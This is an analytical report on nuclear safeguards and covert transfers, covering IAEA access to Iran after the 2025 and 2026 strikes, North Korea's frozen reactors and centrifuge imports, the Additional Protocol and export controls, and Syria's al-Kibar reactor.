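Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff. In July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on a way to resume inspections, but Iran ended that agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's board demanded information about Iran's uranium and centrifuges. During this period inspectors visited some of the 13 undamaged facilities but, according to ThePrint, none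 of the seven that the attacks had damaged. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026) gives the last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium, which was 9,874.9 kg on the day the bombing began in 2025. Most of it was uranium hexafluoride.

| Enrichment of the hexafluoride | Uranium, 13 June 2025 |
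|---|---|
| Up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20 percent | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60 percent | 440.9 kg |

If all of the last batch was enriched to 60 percent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that batch and estimated the rest. Since then they have not known where the uranium is or how much of it survived.

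In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The images could not show what the vehicles carried, and the IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that the site had been illegally attacked and that normal safeguards were impossible under such conditions.

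Access has hardly improved since. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in the first days of June 2026. In September the UK government (2026), citing the next IAEA report, said Iran had allowed no access to any nuclear facility during the period the report covered. That month, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council for non-compliance for the first time in 20 years. By mid-November Iran had allowed two more visits to Bushehr, but none to its enrichment plants.

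The IAEA has never inspected one of those plants, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel complex. Iran had stopped applying the newer rule on reporting facilities in February 2021, so it held that inspectors had no right to the early design information that might have answered these questions. The IAEA says the rule still binds Iran.

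In November 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported. This is a worse position than in 2004, when the agency could account for everything Iran had declared and doubted only whether the declaration was complete.

Iran and the Western powers disagree about who is responsible for the halt in inspections. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that, at the IAEA board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied later that month that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on the sites, according to *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections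 without condemning strikes* (The Times of Israel, 2026). Iran also says its attackers have used the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Both rounds of attacks did follow IAEA findings, so Iran has a reason to distrust inspections, though it can also use this as an excuse to refuse them.

If inspectors return, they will be able to weigh and sample whatever uranium Iran shows them. If some is missing, it would be hard to tell whether Iran diverted it or bombing buried or scattered it. Inspectors could also count centrifuges, but they do not know how many Iran has made since 2021, so they would have no reliable total to compare with their count.

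## North Korea's frozen reactors and imported centrifuges

In 1992, within months of their first inspection, IAEA inspectors found that North Korea had under-reported its plutonium work. From 1994 to 2002, inspectors stayed at its reactors and confirmed that the reactors were shut down. During those years, North Korea was also acquiring centrifuges from Pakistan without any inspector seeing them.

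North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, nearly five years late (Fischer, 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). Before North Korea's first declaration, in May 1992, the IAEA had officially known only of a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a related test assembly. The declaration added a fuel plant, a reprocessing plant that North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory, and three reactors of its own design, two of them unfinished. The finished one, at Yongbyon, had been running since 1986. It used natural uranium in a graphite core, so North Korea could make plutonium without enriching uranium.

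### What the samples showed

North Korea said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods in a single production run in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes three ways the results contradicted the declaration.

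The first concerned dates. One plutonium isotope, plutonium-241, slowly decays into another element, americium-241. Purification removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate:

americium-241 atoms ÷ remaining plutonium-241 atoms = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

Here t is the number of years since purification, and 14.3 years is the half-life of plutonium-241. The ratio is about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. If North Korea had run only one campaign, all the glove-box samples should have given roughly the same age. Instead, they indicated separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

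The laboratories also compared isotopes. Reactor plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, and its share of plutonium-240 grows the longer the fuel is irradiated. If the purified plutonium and the traces left in the waste had come from the same rods, their mixtures should have matched. They did not, so North Korea had probably processed other fuel as well. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated longer than North Korea claimed, and so had yielded more plutonium.

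North Korea replied that old waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the new, and that the IAEA had misjudged how irradiation varied within the reactor. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the glove-box measurements.

The samples could date the work but not show how much plutonium North Korea had made. The undeclared amount was a few tens of grams at most if the extra fuel came from the research reactor, but could be several kilograms if the fuel came from the larger reactor. Albright, also drawing on intelligence, estimated that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. He warned that such estimates could be too high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who guessed too low.

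Waste might have settled the question. American satellite photographs showed two camouflaged sites, apparently waste stores, near the reprocessing plant. One was a two-storey building in early pictures, but someone later piled earth around the lower floor, leaving only one storey visible. Inspectors who went inside in September 1992 saw no basement. North Korea refused to let them return. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party.

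In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, its first attempt to use that power at an undeclared location. North Korea responded in March by giving notice that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect.

Inspectors had another chance to check North Korea's account in spring 1994, when it began to unload the reactor's 8,000 or so fuel rods. They wanted to pick a few hundred from known positions and test whether the rods had been there since 1986, as North Korea claimed, or had replaced an earlier load. North Korea refused and unloaded the rods so fast that nobody could tell where in the core each had been.

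### What the 1994 agreement froze

The dispute brought the United States and North Korea close to war. After former President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang in June 1994, the two governments negotiated a settlement, which the IAEA circulated as the *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994). North Korea agreed to freeze its graphite reactors "and related facilities" and eventually dismantle them. In return, an American-led consortium would build North Korea two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003. Such reactors are less suited to making weapon material. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive up to 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year.

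The freeze covered five facilities, four at Yongbyon and one at Taechon. *Getting Back to Go* (Wolfsthal 2003) gives estimates of their capacity.

| Facility | Condition in 1994 | Yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 5-megawatt reactor | Complete | 6 kg of plutonium |
| 50-megawatt reactor | Under construction | 56 kg of plutonium |
| 200-megawatt reactor (Taechon) | Under construction | 220 kg of plutonium |
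| Radiochemical Laboratory | Had already separated plutonium | Enough to process the fuel from the two smaller reactors |
| Fuel rod fabrication plant | Had already made reactor fuel | Not given |

Inspectors lived at Yongbyon throughout the freeze and used seals and cameras to confirm that nothing restarted. The most sensitive item was the fuel unloaded in 1994, which held an estimated 25 to 30 kg of plutonium. American contractors packed the rods into 400 steel canisters, about 20 in each, and the IAEA sealed the underwater racks that held them. North Korea let the inspectors weigh rods and take simple radiation readings, but not the detailed measurements that would have shown how long each rod had been in the reactor. The IAEA could confirm that the rods stayed in the pond, but it could not answer the question from 1992.

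The Agreed Framework does not contain the word "enrichment". In it, North Korea did promise to "consistently take steps" to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which both countries had renounced enrichment plants. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea*, the two governments were supposed to inspect each other, but their joint commission never agreed on how and had been stalled since 1993. North Korea also remained in the NPT, so it still had to declare any enrichment plant to the IAEA.

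North Korea had promised not to enrich uranium, but nobody could check. The agreement postponed full compliance with safeguards until a "significant portion" of the light-water project was complete. Fischer notes that observers took this to mean at least five to seven years. In his view, the United States had decided that it could accept uncertainty about the plutonium North Korea already had, but not the production of more.

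### How good is the evidence on Pakistan?

In 38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear Enrichment* (2011), former IAEA safeguards chief Olli Heinonen traces North Korea's active pursuit of enrichment to the mid-1990s and says exploratory work probably began up to a decade earlier. He considers it clear that the Khan network gave the programme a key boost, and lists P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, special oils and other equipment among the deliveries from Pakistan.

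Musharraf gave a similar list in his memoir, *In the Line of Fire* (2006). He wrote that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, along with a flow meter and oils, and had coached its experts, who visited secret centrifuge plants. The admission embarrassed Musharraf's country, which makes it more credible. But he blamed Khan alone, and he had good reason to play down the army's part. Khan contradicted him in 2008, telling the Associated Press that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. Musharraf's spokesman denied it. Khan wasn't a neutral witness either, because by then he was trying to take back his confession.

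There is therefore good evidence that North Korea received some centrifuges and training, although inspectors have never seen the machines. The number of centrifuges rests mainly on Musharraf's word. It is less certain whether Pakistan traded them for missiles. Pakistan bought North Korean missile technology in the same decade, and Khan's laboratory handled it, so the two sides had the contacts and a motive for barter. Musharraf insisted that Pakistan paid cash for the missiles. Both accounts could be partly true if the government paid cash and Khan added centrifuges to improve the deal, which is close to what Corera suspects.

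Two dozen centrifuges could not have produced a useful amount of weapon-grade uranium. They were valuable as models to copy, and the training probably mattered as much. North Korea still had to make or buy thousands of components, and *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) cites research that found suspicious purchases through companies in China.

North Korea may also have supplied the network. Hecker mentions reports that the uranium hexafluoride recovered in Libya included a North Korean shipment, and *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report* (Albright and Brannan, 2011) notes that the IAEA addressed the origin of the Libyan cylinders again that year. If the reports are right, North Korea could make hexafluoride while inspectors were living at Yongbyon. It was also suspected of supplying a reactor to Syria.

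### From an accusation to a bomb test

In October 2002 the United States announced that a North Korean official had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. North Korea then denied having one, and repeated the denial to Hecker on all six of his trips before 2010. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. American officials later became less certain, and in 2007 one told the Senate that they had only moderate confidence that the programme still existed.

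The IAEA could not check the accusation. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records that the agency wrote to North Korea on 17 and 18 October, asking whether the American report was accurate and offering to send a team. North Korea never gave a direct answer. The inspectors already in the country could watch the frozen plants, but the freeze gave them no right to search for centrifuges elsewhere.

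The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries, and on 12 December North Korea announced that it was ending the freeze. Between 21 and 24 December its technicians cut the seals and disabled the cameras at the reactor, the fuel pond, the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant. They told the IAEA that the freeze had been an arrangement with the United States and did not concern the agency. The last two inspectors were due to leave on 31 December. In January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

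North Korea soon removed the stored rods from the pond and extracted their plutonium. When Hecker, a former director of the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, visited Yongbyon in January 2004, his hosts showed him a sample of the plutonium metal. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, using plutonium from the same source.

### The hall that Hecker saw

North Korea shut the Yongbyon reactor again in July 2007 and let inspectors return, but expelled them in 2009. That September it announced that its enrichment experiments had succeeded. Foreigners learned that it had built an enrichment plant only because North Korean officials told them. According to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*, the first to hear was Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy who visited in early November 2010. He told his hosts that nobody would believe the plant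 was peaceful unless they showed it to inspectors, or at least to Hecker.

Hecker arrived on 12 November. He had expected a few small cascades. Through the windows of an observation deck he saw two long halls with more than a thousand centrifuges, and a control room that would have looked modern in America. The chief process engineer gave him these figures:

- 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades
- uranium enriched to 3.5 percent on average, as fuel for a small light-water reactor under construction nearby
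- a capacity of 8,000 kg SWU a year (a separative work unit, or SWU, measures how much sorting of isotopes a plant does)

Hecker calculated from the stated capacity that the plant could produce up to 2 tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year. If North Korea rearranged the cascades, it could make up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium instead. At 90 percent enrichment, that would contain 36 kg of uranium-235, or nearly one and a half significant quantities.

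Most of these numbers came from the hosts. Hecker could not confirm that the machines were running, though nothing he saw ruled it out. The engineer denied that they were P-1s and said that the rotors contained iron, so Hecker concluded that they were most likely P-2s with steel rotors. Libya's suppliers had failed to make such rotors, and Iran's contractor had decided that his country could not make them. The engineer also said that North Korea had made every component itself and had modelled the centrifuges on those at a Japanese plant and at Almelo, the Dutch plant that Khan had visited in the 1970s.

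Hecker's North Korean hosts told him that construction had begun only in April 2009, some 19 months before his visit. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, concluded that if the North Korean statements were accurate, the country had done better than Iran in less time. Cascades of that size usually take much longer to bring into full operation, so the speed is a reason to suspect that engineers had practised at another site. Hecker worried most that there was a second plant, of the same size or larger, already set up to make weapon-grade uranium.

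He had good reason to think such a plant could stay hidden. The one he saw was in a building where North Korea had once made fuel rods, and he had visited that building in February 2008 to check that the equipment was disabled. Foreign governments had watched Yongbyon from above for decades but had not detected the conversion.

### Was the freeze a failure?

The case against the freeze is that North Korea took the oil and the promise of two reactors, then worked on a route to the bomb that the inspectors were not watching. Critics had complained since 1994 that North Korea was being rewarded for stopping something it should never have done. The verification may also have given false comfort, because the reports from Yongbyon, though correct year after year, covered only five facilities and whatever else North Korea had declared.

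But North Korea also did not make the plutonium it could have. The small reactor could have produced 6 kg a year, or about 48 kg over eight years, and the stored rods held another 25 to 30 kg. Together that is about 75 kg, enough for some 15 weapons at Wolfsthal's rate of roughly 5 kg each. The larger reactors could have added far more. Fischer reports that the 50-megawatt reactor was due for completion in 1995, and Wolfsthal estimated that all three reactors together could supply more than 50 weapons a year. The two larger reactors might well have been finished late or run badly, but in the end neither ever ran. By 2010 a North Korean official described them to Hecker as "ruined concrete structures and iron scrap".

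Nobody has shown that North Korea enriched enough uranium for even one weapon before the freeze ended. In 2002 the uranium programme was a future danger, while the plutonium in the pond could be ready for use within months. *Did North Korea Cheat*, written after the breakdown, argues on similar grounds that Washington should deal with the separated plutonium first and leave enrichment plants to the final stages of disarmament. It also warns against acting on worst-case readings of limited intelligence.

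On balance, the freeze was worth keeping, because its collapse gave North Korea the plutonium for its first bombs and did nothing to stop the centrifuges. The American decision in 2002 was still hard, since few governments could go on sending oil to a country they believed was cheating, and North Korea was the one that cut the seals. But the United States had a choice between confronting North Korea over enrichment and keeping the plutonium locked up while it tried to negotiate about enrichment too.

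Extending the freeze to uranium would have been hard in any case. The reactors were large, known structures, but as the Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* explains, outsiders did not know how many enrichment sites there were, where they were or how far the work had progressed, so inspectors would have needed a detailed declaration from North Korea before they could start. Prompt, full safeguards in 1994 would not necessarily have revealed the centrifuge imports either, since Iran and Libya were both under comprehensive safeguards when they bought centrifuges.

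### Enrichment today

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and public information. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists three places where North Korea is believed to enrich uranium: Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that four plants were running every day, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

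In April 2026 Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said a new building at Yongbyon suggested a significant increase in capacity, but one that was "not easy to calculate" without a visit, Euronews (2026) reported. The agency based this on the building's exterior, which resembles the plant at Kangson. By September it had estimated that the building could hold up to 28 cascades, according to Financial News (2026). Cascades the size of the six Hecker saw would contain about 9,300 centrifuges in total, but nobody outside North Korea knows how large the cascades are or how many are installed. The IAEA also thought an enlarged annex at Kangson had been in use since early in the year.

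On 18 November 2026 Grossi told the IAEA's board that North Korea was extending the original Yongbyon enrichment plant again. Construction had begun in mid-September, and by late October the new part was "externally complete".

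## How the nuclear regime was extended to transfers, and how well that has worked

Governments have twice changed the rules to catch more transfers between countries. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, governments gave the IAEA more information and wider access, and put industrial goods with nuclear uses under export control. After the Khan network was exposed in 2003 and 2004, they focused on private dealers and their cargoes, and left most of the new work to customs officers, prosecutors and navies.

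| Change | Year | Main prompt | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1992 | Iraq | Governments can refuse to license industrial goods that a nuclear programme could use |
| Additional Protocol | 1997 | Iraq | The IAEA learns about centrifuge making and listed exports, and can visit undeclared places |
| Acquisition path analysis | From the 2000s | Iraq | IAEA planners compare all the routes to weapon material, including imports |
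| Proliferation Security Initiative | 2003 | A North Korean missile shipment | Participants can stop a cargo that one of them has identified |
| Security Council resolution 1540 | 2004 | The Khan network and fear of terrorism | Every country must outlaw and police private trade in such goods |
| Catch-all controls across the suppliers' group | 2004 | The Khan network | Governments can stop unlisted goods if they suspect the purpose |
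| IAEA trade analysis | 2004 | The Khan network | Analysts can compare suspicious enquiries that companies have received |

### The Additional Protocol

IAEA staff could adopt some improvements at once, such as taking environmental samples at sites they already visited. Others needed new legal authority and became the Additional Protocol. An IAEA account of the negotiations records that the staff put a draft to the Board of Governors in June 1996. Governments repeatedly objected that the proposals would force them to change their national laws, according to a negotiating history that Baker cites. Developing countries also feared that the cost would come out of funds for technical assistance. The following year, the board approved the standard text, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997).

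A state with a protocol in force has to tell the IAEA about:

- each place that makes centrifuge rotor tubes or assembles centrifuges, and the scale of the work
- government-backed research on enrichment, reprocessing and related processes, even if it involves no nuclear material
- nuclear material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards, with its uses and locations
- each export of listed nuclear equipment, every three months
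- its plans for developing its nuclear industry over the next ten years

These duties cover much of what Iran hid. With a protocol in force, Iran would have had to declare the Kalaye workshop once its engineers began assembling centrifuges there, whether or not they had any uranium. A government can still leave a workshop out of its declaration, but the omission then breaks an agreement, and inspectors who learn of the workshop can show a violation without finding uranium there.

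The list of activities includes making rotor tubes and assembling centrifuges, but not making other centrifuge parts. SCOPE, the Malaysian factory that supplied Libya, made only parts that do not rotate, so Malaysia would not have had to declare it as a centrifuge manufacturer. The omission of designs is a larger gap. The protocol's definition of research covers the production and processing of nuclear material but not weapon design, and its export list covers equipment and materials but not drawings. Even if every country in the Khan network's supply chain had signed and obeyed a protocol, none would have had to report the sale of a disc of weapon designs.

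The protocol also widens access. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection. They can also ask to see declared workshops and research centres to resolve a question or inconsistency. The IAEA may name any other location in the country, but inspectors must first take environmental samples there. They may look around and take other measurements only if the samples leave the question open. This procedure is better at detecting a hidden plant that has handled uranium than a warehouse of new centrifuge parts, which would leave no uranium particles to sample.

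The protocol limits some of these rights. A state that cannot provide access to a named location only has to make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA at a nearby location or by other means. The protocol also forbids the IAEA to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors need a reason to choose one place over another.

### When the exporter reports and the importer says nothing

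The protocol deals with transfer most directly through export reports. Suppose a company in country A ships 600 specially made centrifuge parts to country B on 10 January, and both countries have protocols in force. A must report the type of part, the quantity, the export date and where in B the customer intends to use them. The report is due within 60 days of the end of the quarter, so by 30 May.

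B does not have to report the purchase on its own initiative. The IAEA's 1998 correction to its *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* makes clear that an importer confirms, when asked, what another state has reported sending to it. IAEA analysts compare A's report with B's declarations and notice that B has declared no centrifuge work. On 1 June they ask B about the parts, and B has until 31 July to answer.

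If B confirms the purchase, it has to name the location, and inspectors can ask to go there. If B denies the purchase or doesn't reply, the IAEA has a contradiction to investigate. A's government can produce the licence and shipping papers, and B has to explain why its neighbour would invent a sale. The agency must first give B a chance to clear the matter up, and can then ask to take samples at the address in A's report. B may have moved the parts by then, because they left A nearly seven months earlier. But the IAEA now knows that B has bought centrifuge parts and is hiding them, which it could not have learned from B's uranium accounts.

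But if the company smuggles the parts out, or A's government is secretly the supplier, A reports nothing. The IAEA then has no reason to ask B, and B breaks no rule about imports by staying silent. The two countries' records match because the sale appears in neither. B would still have to declare a workshop where it assembled the parts, but if it didn't, inspectors would find no sign of the workshop in the trade reports.

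False destinations cause a similar failure even when a government reports honestly. Malaysia might have reported SCOPE's parts as exports to Dubai, because that was the address on the papers, and a Dubai trader could have confirmed their arrival. The record would have led to Libya only if the United Arab Emirates had then reported exporting the parts, but the traders' business depended on officials not knowing what was in the crates.

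### Controls on suppliers and shipments

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's original list covered goods made especially for nuclear use. Iraq had bought many ordinary industrial goods instead, so in 1992 the group's members agreed on a second list for dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools and high-strength alloys, which have both civilian and nuclear uses. Members also tell one another when they refuse an export licence, so a buyer refused by one country can't simply order the same item from another.

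The Khan network got around export control lists by choosing goods just below their technical limits. The usual answer is catch-all controls, which let a government require a licence for any item, listed or not, if it has reason to think the item will go to a nuclear weapons programme. Germany and the United States had adopted such rules by the early 1990s, and the suppliers' group added them to its guidelines in 2004.

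A catch-all rule applies only once someone is suspicious. It would have given Dutch officials grounds to stop the steel tubes that Pakistan bought in 1976, but it would not have helped a Malaysian customs officer who thought SCOPE's parts were for the oil industry.

Malaysia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates were outside the suppliers' group. The United Nations Security Council responded to this gap in April 2004 with resolution 1540, less than three months after Khan's televised confession. The resolution binds every UN member, including countries that never joined the NPT. Members may not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and they must outlaw such trade and control exports, transit, brokering and financing. Pakistan passed an export control law later that year, followed by the Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010.

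Resolution 1540 is the broadest legal response to the Khan affair, but nobody inspects compliance. Governments report on their own laws to a committee, and each decides for itself which controls are appropriate. The resolution's main prohibitions concern people acting without a state's lawful authority. They fit Khan's case well if he acted on his own, but not if Pakistan's army had approved his dealings. The duty to control exports would apply either way.

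The Proliferation Security Initiative predates the public exposure of Khan's network, though it is often described as a response to Khan. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, then had to let it go because there was no legal ground to keep the cargo. President Bush announced the initiative the following May. Participants promise to search suspicious cargoes in their own ports and waters, share information, and consider requests to board ships that fly their flags. The initiative has no treaty and creates no new right to stop ships on the high seas.

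The initiative can therefore stop a transfer only after someone has detected it. Without intelligence about its cargo, nothing would have distinguished the BBC China from the thousands of other ships on the same route.

The IAEA's own trade analysis is meant to produce some of that knowledge. In 2004 the agency set up a small unit to study covert nuclear trade, and it asks companies, through their governments, to pass on suspicious enquiries. A manufacturer may think little of a request for unusual magnets, but an analyst who sees that the same trading company has also asked two other firms for special steel and vacuum equipment has a possible centrifuge programme to investigate. Failed purchases are useful too, whereas the protocol's reports cover only exports that took place. But companies and governments take part voluntarily, and a complicit supplier will not report his customer.

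Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, considers the response to the events of 2003 inadequate. Goldschmidt (2018), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, contrasts it with the Additional Protocol and writes that "no comparable measures were adopted". That judgment undervalues resolution 1540, but he is right that inspectors gained no comparable legal powers. In September 2005 the IAEA said that it needed to interview individuals in Iran and see procurement records, dual-use equipment and certain military workshops. Neither Iran's safeguards agreement nor the Additional Protocol guaranteed this access.

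People and purchase records can matter more than uranium for tracing a transfer. Inspectors learned of Libya's early dealings with Khan from members of his network. Goldschmidt proposes that the Security Council agree in advance to require any state that the IAEA finds in non-compliance to give inspectors wider access for a limited time. The permanent members could still veto later sanctions, but inspectors would not have to wait for a debate over their powers each time.

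In 2003 the agency's board agreed to raise the safeguards budget by 22 percent in real terms over four years. The Carnegie Endowment commentary argued in 2011 that even greater resources would not have changed the agency's work in Iran and North Korea, because the obstacles were insufficient legal authority and cooperation.

### Mapping the routes to a weapon

Inspectors cannot search everywhere, so the IAEA also changed how it decides where to look. It uses acquisition path analysis, which begins with a state's nuclear material, plants, industry and scientific skills. Analysts list every technically plausible way the state could get material for a weapon, estimate how long each would take, and plan inspections to cover the most important steps. They are supposed to assess the state's capabilities without judging its intentions.

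For a country with one research reactor and no enrichment plant, the routes might include:

- taking fuel from the reactor
- secretly irradiating uranium in the reactor and separating the plutonium
- building a hidden centrifuge plant with imported machines
- importing weapon-usable material

Traditional accountancy is strongest on the first of these. The analysis makes planners consider the others too and shows them what to look for, such as purchases of centrifuge parts or research on plutonium separation.

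It also lets the agency shift its inspection effort. In Baker's example, if the IAEA knows of no plutonium reprocessing plant in a state, inspectors might visit the state's spent fuel less often and spend more time on its enrichment plants. By the end of 2017 the IAEA had prepared state-level plans of this kind for 62 countries.

Secret transfers can make the estimates behind such a plan wrong. If the country in Baker's example secretly bought a reprocessing plant, its spent fuel would become much more dangerous while inspectors were visiting it less often. The negotiators of 1970 made a similar error when they assumed that most countries could not build an enrichment plant. Planners can now correct a mistaken estimate with trade reports, satellite images and samples, but the method is only as reliable as that information.

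### The reactor at al-Kibar

Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor, is a hard test of these reforms. Syria built it after the Additional Protocol became available, and the reactor was still unfinished when the measures of 2003 and 2004 were introduced. Israel bombed it in September 2007. The main technical account is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011).

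The building was about the size of North Korea's reactor building at Yongbyon. Added walls and roof sections disguised its shape. Within seven weeks of the bombing, Syria had removed much of the equipment, then demolished and buried the rest. The IAEA received information about the site only in 2008, and its director general later complained about the delay and about the use of force before inspectors could establish the facts.

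Syria said the building had been a military installation for missiles. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and they took samples that contained graphite, stainless steel and particles of processed natural uranium. Syria blamed the uranium on Israeli munitions, but the IAEA thought this unlikely because of the particles' shape and distribution.

The plumbing was more revealing, because satellite images showed that before the bombing, pipes led from pumps on the Euphrates to the destroyed building, and another pipe carried water back to the river, as a reactor's cooling system would. Syria said the pumps had supplied a civilian water treatment plant about 5 km away, but the images showed no connection to that plant until after the bombing, when Syria laid one.

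Syria's purchases gave the IAEA further evidence. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that improves the radiation shielding of concrete. Syria said the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as filtering acid. The Syrian agency stopped the deliveries after the bombing. In May 2011, more than three and a half years after the attack, the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month, the IAEA's board repeated that conclusion in a resolution and criticised Syria's refusal to cooperate (IAEA, 2011).

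Governments had told the IAEA that North Korea helped build the reactor, but Syria denied it. The reactor's resemblance to the one at Yongbyon supports the allegation, though the IAEA did not rule in its 2011 assessment on who had supplied the design or equipment.

None of the new measures is known to have exposed the project while it was under way. Syria was already required to report the reactor's design early, but did not. Neither Syria nor North Korea had an Additional Protocol in force. The protocol's export list includes complete reactors and large quantities of reactor-grade graphite, but the seller and buyer both kept the deal secret, so there were no reports to match. Barite is common in industry, so a seller had little reason to be suspicious. IAEA inspectors asked about Syria's purchases only after the bombing, when the purchases could help explain what the building had been.

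A protocol might have helped if someone had tipped off the inspectors before September 2007. They could then have asked to take samples at the site, and a Syrian refusal would have been informative. But the governments that knew about the reactor didn't tell them. Baker concludes that the IAEA needs tips from intelligence services when it looks for undeclared sites. Al-Kibar shows that a government may withhold such a tip if it prefers to bomb the site.

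Inspectors made much more progress after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in late 2024. In July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about undeclared nuclear material, and the following month Grossi and his team returned to the reactor site, the first access there since 2008 (Fayez and Dincel, 2026, *Syria grants IAEA access to Deir ez-Zor site for 1st time*). Excavation was under way. According to Ya Libnan's *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026), the team also saw several tons of natural uranium metal at an undeclared location outside Damascus and a large store of graphite elsewhere.

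In September 2026, 19 years after the bombing, the agency dropped its earlier caution and reported that Syria had been building a reactor, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The uranium metal had been missing from Syria's accounts all that time, and inspectors still had to inventory it fully.

### How long detection took

The table counts from the first known or suspected transfer of technology for producing weapon material. It leaves out openly supplied research reactors and Libya's early purchases of yellowcake.

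| Country | First transfer | First public exposure | Years between | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | About 1988 | 1991 | About 3 | Inspectors with special powers after the Gulf War |
| Iran | 1987 | August 2002 | 15 | An exiled opposition group, perhaps with a government's help |
| Libya | About 1991 | December 2003 | About 12 | American and British intelligence |
| North Korea | Between the mid-1990s and 2000 | October 2002 | 2 to about 7 | American intelligence |
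| Syria | Between 1997 and 2001 | September 2007 | 6 to 10 | Israeli intelligence |

Several starting dates are uncertain. The Iraqi date refers to centrifuge designs that German engineers brought to Baghdad. For Syria, American intelligence officials said in 2008 that cooperation with North Korea had probably begun as early as 1997, and construction in 2001.

Routine inspections did not make the first discovery in any of the five cases. Iraq's delay was relatively short because inspectors gained wide access to the country after a war. The other figures measure how long it took the public to find out. Intelligence services can find out much sooner, and in Libya's case they did so more than three years before the public.

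Every transfer in the table began before the reforms of 2003 and 2004, so the table cannot show whether those reforms have shortened the delay. It also includes only transfers that were discovered. No supply network on the scale of Khan's has been exposed since, which may mean that the new controls deter such trade or that a successor has avoided detection.

### The protocol's record

Baker found no known major failure of safeguards in a state with an Additional Protocol. He also called these protocols "nearly untested", because he knew of only one state, Iran, that had pursued a weapons programme while applying one. Inspectors have used the protocol to uncover past undeclared work in Egypt and South Korea, but that work was small-scale research.

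Even Iran is an imperfect test of the protocol. It never ratified its protocol and applied it only voluntarily, most recently from January 2016 to February 2021. During that period, inspectors sampled three undeclared locations, at least some of which governments had pointed out to them, and found particles of processed uranium at all three. Iran delayed two of the visits for more than six months, although the protocol provides for 24 hours' notice.

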